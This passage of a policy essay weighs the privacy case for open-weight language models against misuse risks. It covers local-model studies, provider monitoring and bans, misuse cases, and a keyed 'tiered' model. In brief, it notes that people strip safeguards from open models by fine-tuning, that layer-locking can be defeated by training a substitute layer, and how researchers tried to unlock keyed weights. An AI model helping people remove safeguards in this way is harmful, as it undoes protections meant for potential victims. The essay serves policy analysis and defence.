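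Advocates of open weights can reply that these services are available only on the vendor's conditions. Google decides whether to offer Gemini this way, to whom and at what price, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. Anthropic's change of policy in June gives this reply some support, because customers with zero data retention kept it on older models but could not assume that it would extend to new ones. Open weights don't guarantee access to new models either, because a developer can stop releasing them, leaving users with an ageing one.

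Vendors have their own reason to avoid on-premises deployment, since a customer who controls the server might steal the weights. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang et al., EMNLP 2025) looks for a way to prevent this while still letting customers fine-tune the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and earlier work on small models locked only the last one inside secure hardware. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could get around this in a large model by querying it many times and training a substitute for the hidden layer. Locking a few of the first layers protected the model better and left customers about as free to fine-tune it. They tested the method on five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

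If this approach worked on the largest models, more vendors might be willing to install their models on customers' premises. That would weaken the claim that confidential work needs open weights, but vendors would still choose their customers and set the price.

### What keeping data local costs

The loss in quality from running a model locally is smallest for simple, repetitive work. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared five open-weight models running on a laptop with 32 GB of memory with four commercial API models on 34 political-science tasks, such as classifying texts by topic or stance. Hilbig scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false positives and missed cases.

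The best API model for each task scored an average of 0.015 higher than the best local model, though the local model matched or beat it on 9 tasks. Scores were almost equal on the simplest tasks, at 0.740 through the API and 0.735 on the laptop, but the gap grew to 0.05 on the most complex. One of the four API models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is open-weight, so the study compares local with remote models more than open with closed ones. Cost was a minor factor, since labelling all 16,425 texts would have cost about $71 with OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and about $4 with a smaller OpenAI model.

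Small models struggle with harder work. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight models could prepare data from Next Steps, a survey that has followed young people in England since they were 14. Data-access rules often forbid researchers to send such records to an outside AI service. The models had to write and run code for 20 tasks, and the researchers checked the results against a dataset prepared by humans. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, which needs a high-end consumer machine, completed 75% of the tasks. The smallest had 8 billion parameters, about as many as a high-end phone can hold, and produced nothing usable because it could not reliably follow the required output format.

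A 14-billion-parameter model made a more dangerous mistake. Its code ran without warnings but mislabelled missing incomes, which reversed the apparent relationship between having paid work at 19 and income at 32. Nixon and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results cannot show how much quality researchers lose by using local models. But they show that a good home computer can do most of this work if someone checks the results.

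Letting a model reason for longer can recover some of the lost quality. In tests by Alkiek and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 78.8% of medical exam questions correctly, taking about 10 seconds per question. When it reasoned first, it reached 86.2% but took 81 seconds, even on a data-centre processor. With their own method, in which the model reasons only when its quick answer looks wrong, it reached 85.7% in 33 seconds.

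For companies with servers, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, compared both cost and quality. One developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron spent 28 days programming with Anthropic's Claude Opus through its API, then 28 days with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on the firm's own hardware. Repairs made up 45.9% of the code changes in the first period and 74.9% in the second. The researchers added the cost of the developer's repair time, at 15 minutes a repair and $35 an hour:

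| Set-up | Computing and upkeep | Repair time | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through the API | $8,785 | $989 | $9,774 |
| GLM on a shared server | $3,453 | $2,406 | $5,859 |
| GLM on a dedicated server | $11,645 | $2,406 | $14,051 |

Running locally therefore saved 40% if colleagues shared the server and cost 44% more if they didn't. The 40% figure assumes the developer paid for only 160 of the period's 672 hours, although the coding agents also ran unattended around the clock. The saving disappears if the developer pays for more than about 405 hours. The quality result is also hard to generalise from, because the developer was the study's first author and the coding software changed along with the model. The researchers had also quantized GLM to about 4 bits per weight, which may have caused some of the extra repairs.

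On benchmarks, the best open-weight models are much closer to closed ones than those repair rates suggest. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months. Peng and colleagues report that in July 2026 GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Their comparison left out Claude Fable 5, a more capable model Anthropic had released in June, so the full gap was probably wider.

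GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a laptop, at about 465 GB even when quantized. A company with a suitable server can run a model that is only months behind the frontier and keep its data on site. Someone with only a laptop or a phone can run only a much weaker model, and usually can't get the enterprise terms that would make a closed model safer to use.

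## Does the risk of misuse defeat the argument?

Local deployment hides prompts from the model's developer, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal. NTIA acknowledged this in 2024, and it is the most serious objection to the privacy argument. The objection is weak for small language models that people can run at home, but much stronger for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Privacy alone does not justify releasing all frontier models.

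### What closed providers can do about misuse

A company that runs its own model can look for suspicious requests, investigate and ban the accounts behind them, and improve the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. A closed provider can also withdraw a whole model, which works only if the weights have stayed with the developer. In June 2026, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentioned that US officials had allowed a limited return of Anthropic's Mythos models after earlier restrictions.

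Open developers cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can undo that training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, so the worry is about highly motivated users.

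Developers also can't reverse a release. If a developer deletes the official copy of a model, the copies people have downloaded still work. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another, so no single website could take it down.

One case involves both closed and open-weight models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the company banned the account and found matching hashtags and memes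 online. The user's other reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, using hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI does not say which model, if any, wrote the material about Takaichi.

Gladstein wanted local AI to protect dissidents from the police, but in this case the police were apparently using it against them. OpenAI learned of the operation only because the user used ChatGPT for the paperwork, and someone who did everything on a local model would have left no such record. Much of the published evidence on misuse comes from closed providers describing their own services, so it is a poor guide to how often people misuse open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as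 evidence that they are safe.

### How much monitoring achieves

Defenders of open weights can reply that monitoring often fails. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. Social media companies seem to have hurt the campaign more, since the ChatGPT user reported that they removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The posts that OpenAI found attracted very little attention.

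Providers can also act too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used Claude to break into companies. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. They also stole AI API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

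Providers sometimes need outside help to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with exposing a Cambodian fraud network. Bans also have limited effect because banned users can switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding offenders who seemed to use several models.

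These failures weaken the objection but don't remove it. A late ban still interrupts an operation, and the provider can use what it learned to block the next one. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found no malicious cyber operations on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though it can count only what it detects. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. If that is right, safeguards are most useful on the models that could do the most damage, and removing them from those models would matter most.

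Some closed services are nearly as private as local deployment, so their providers see little of how they are used. Zero data retention limits what a provider can learn from past requests, and Google cannot monitor prompts on an air-gapped Gemini server. But vendors choose who gets these services, whereas with open weights anyone can use the model unobserved, including people no vendor would approve.

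### Acting against the misuse itself

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, would rather governments regulate particular high-risk uses of AI than restrict the sharing of models. Castro (2024) told NTIA that bank robbers' use of getaway cars led the US government to strengthen law enforcement, not to ban cars. Penalties for misuse would also fit this approach.

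This works best when the offender has to do something visible. A scammer must contact victims and collect money, and a propagandist needs accounts that people will see. WhatsApp's tip and the removal of the anti-Takaichi accounts, for example, would have worked whatever model the offenders had used. Penalties are much less effective against officials who act for their own government from abroad, and they come too late for a harm as large as a biological attack. A criminal who runs a model locally also leaves no prompts with a provider for investigators to find.

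### Other people's privacy

The privacy argument is about the privacy of the person using the model, but open weights can also harm the privacy of people who never use one. The clearest cases are sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material.

NTIA found that open models had made both much easier to produce, at little or no cost, and that women and teenagers suffered most. It concluded that the volume and speed of production added risk beyond that of closed models and older technology. Someone did use a closed model to make the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but providers of closed models can restrict prompts and ban people who try to make such images.

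NTIA's main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters. The agency's report covered models starting at 10 billion parameters, more than ten times that size, and NTIA wrote in July 2024 that no open-weight image generator yet exceeded that threshold. A restriction on large models would therefore have missed the best-documented harm. Image generators and language models also need separate decisions, because this harm doesn't count against a hospital's language model, which cannot generate images. The wish to summarise patient notes in private likewise doesn't justify releasing an image generator that people can easily use for abuse.

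Memorised training data is a less certain danger. NTIA did not settle how much training data models memorise or how much of that data identifies real people, and Hugging Face argued that having the weights helps an attacker only slightly. Even Castro wanted a government programme to test for memorisation because it can reveal private information. If someone finds such a leak, a closed provider can filter the output or retire the model, but an open developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

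### Risk compared with what?

People usually respond to lists of possible harms by asking how much risk open weights add. Stanford HAI (2024), in a comment to NTIA signed by 21 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, called this marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. Assessing it requires specifying the threat, considering existing attacks and defences, producing evidence of added risk, asking how well society could adapt, and stating the assumptions.

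The researchers applied this test to published studies in seven areas, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. They found persuasive evidence of marginal risk in only one, child sexual abuse material. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for non-consensual intimate images. Although they favoured open models, they therefore found significant added risk in two areas, both of which involve serious violations of other people's privacy.

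The low rating for software flaws now looks outdated. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, and found that its cyber ability was four to seven months behind that of the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. These tests measure ability rather than harm, but the 2024 assessment concerned far weaker models.

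Developers can apply the test before release, while they can still decide against releasing the model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, then comparing it with other models. The fine-tuned model fell short of OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biological know-how. Other leading open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

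That result shows a weakness in marginal reasoning. If rival open models are already nearly as good as experts, releasing another adds little risk, even though the total may be high. Each release in a series could pass the marginal test while the total risk grew. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Comparing test scores also fails to address the monitoring objection, because an open model can be riskier than an equally capable closed one when nobody can ban its users.

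### Is a model like encryption?

Castro's comparison with encryption is the most directly relevant to privacy. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. The US restricted exports of strong encryption at the time, and the government investigated Zimmermann before dropping the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to realise that the restrictions deprived Americans of security without keeping encryption from criminals. He expected limits on open models to fail in the same way.

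Both technologies give privacy to everyone, including criminals, and nobody can recall either once it is on the internet. Castro also argued that the United States can do little about models released abroad. That point is stronger now that Chinese companies release leading open models such as Kimi and GLM.

But encryption only conceals what people do, whereas a capable model can do part of the work of an attack. Weak encryption protects no one from a capable eavesdropper, but a modest language model can still summarise a patient's notes in private, so a government could restrict the most dangerous models without abolishing private AI. And while one programmer could write PGP, few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so governments can intervene with those companies before release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*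 that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish weights.

Advocates also compare open weights with open-source software, which benefits when many people inspect the code and fix its flaws. Withers (2024) gave three reasons to doubt the analogy in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*. With software, the main worry is that an attacker will exploit a flaw, but with a powerful model the user may be the attacker. People can read source code but not a model's billions of learned numbers. Even when researchers understand a model's weakness, they usually have no simple patch for it.

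Withers, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, still listed self-hosting among the benefits of open weights. His criticism does not weaken the privacy argument, because a hospital only needs to run the weights, not understand them. But it rebuts one answer to the misuse objection, the claim that openness will make models safer as it often does software.

### Does confidential work need frontier models?

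Privacy is a reason to release a new model only if some confidential task needs it and the people who do that task can run it. Many tasks don't need a new model. In Hilbig's study, models running on a laptop classified political texts almost as well as commercial ones, and people can keep using models that are already public for such work. Most individuals also can't run the largest models on a computer they own. For the same reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

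But some confidential work needs a strong model, and the amount will probably grow. Nixon and colleagues found that small models failed, sometimes silently, at preparing survey data. A hospital might reasonably want the best available help with a difficult diagnosis. Software security is a harder case, because the argument for private access is strongest where misuse is most dangerous. A company looking for flaws in its unpublished code has good reason to keep that code in-house, and it wants a model at least as good as its attackers'. But a model that finds flaws for the company can also find them for an attacker.

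Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM, faced this choice in August 2026. Its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai had published the previous model's weights, so it evidently thought this one needed more caution.

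One compromise is for developers to delay releasing the weights while defenders use the model to repair their systems. Organisations would lose some months of private access but keep the models they already have. Delay would not settle every case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. Small models also keep improving, so abilities that now require a server may eventually fit on a laptop, and restricting them would then take away personal privacy too.

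### Locking part of a model

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to releasing all of a model or none of it. It describes a "tiered" language model whose weights anyone can download but whose sensitive abilities work only with a secret key. The key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights by swapping small components between the model's layers. Earlier researchers had trained models to respond to a password in the prompt, but a little fine-tuning could unlock those models without it.

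Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The movable weights learn only from the keyed version, while the rest learn from both. This teaches the public version to rely little on the movable weights. The developer then trains only those weights on the sensitive material, and tries to minimise:

error on the sensitive data + β × change in the public version's behaviour

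The number β sets how heavily the training penalises changes to the public version.

The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters and used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and won more than 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test. Without it, the model showed no improvement in Spanish and won about 15%. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Training it this way took roughly 5% more computation when the keyed version learned at every twentieth step.

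El Feghali and colleagues then tried to break the lock. They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, and it learned those but revealed none of the others. They recovered almost nothing until they applied more than 90% of the key. They could partly identify the movable weights from their size, but couldn't determine how to rearrange them. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could try other methods, that they have no mathematical proof of security, and that larger models may behave differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the larger model they tested.

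The lock also protects only what the developer has put behind it. In the biography test, the public version learned facts that the attackers already had as quickly as an ordinary model did, so people could still teach it harmful skills from other sources. Some abilities may also be hard to separate. Withers observed that the best coding models are, or derive from, the most capable general-purpose models, which suggests that the ability to carry out cyberattacks may come partly from ordinary training.

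If the method worked at full scale, an approved hospital or security team could unlock a strong model on its own server without sending anyone a prompt. The developer would still decide whom to approve, and a dissident would be unlikely to get a key. The developer would also be unable to see what approved users did afterwards. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would be smaller than 300 kilobytes, so one careless or dishonest holder could easily leak it. The developer could not recall a leaked key, just as it could not recall the weights.
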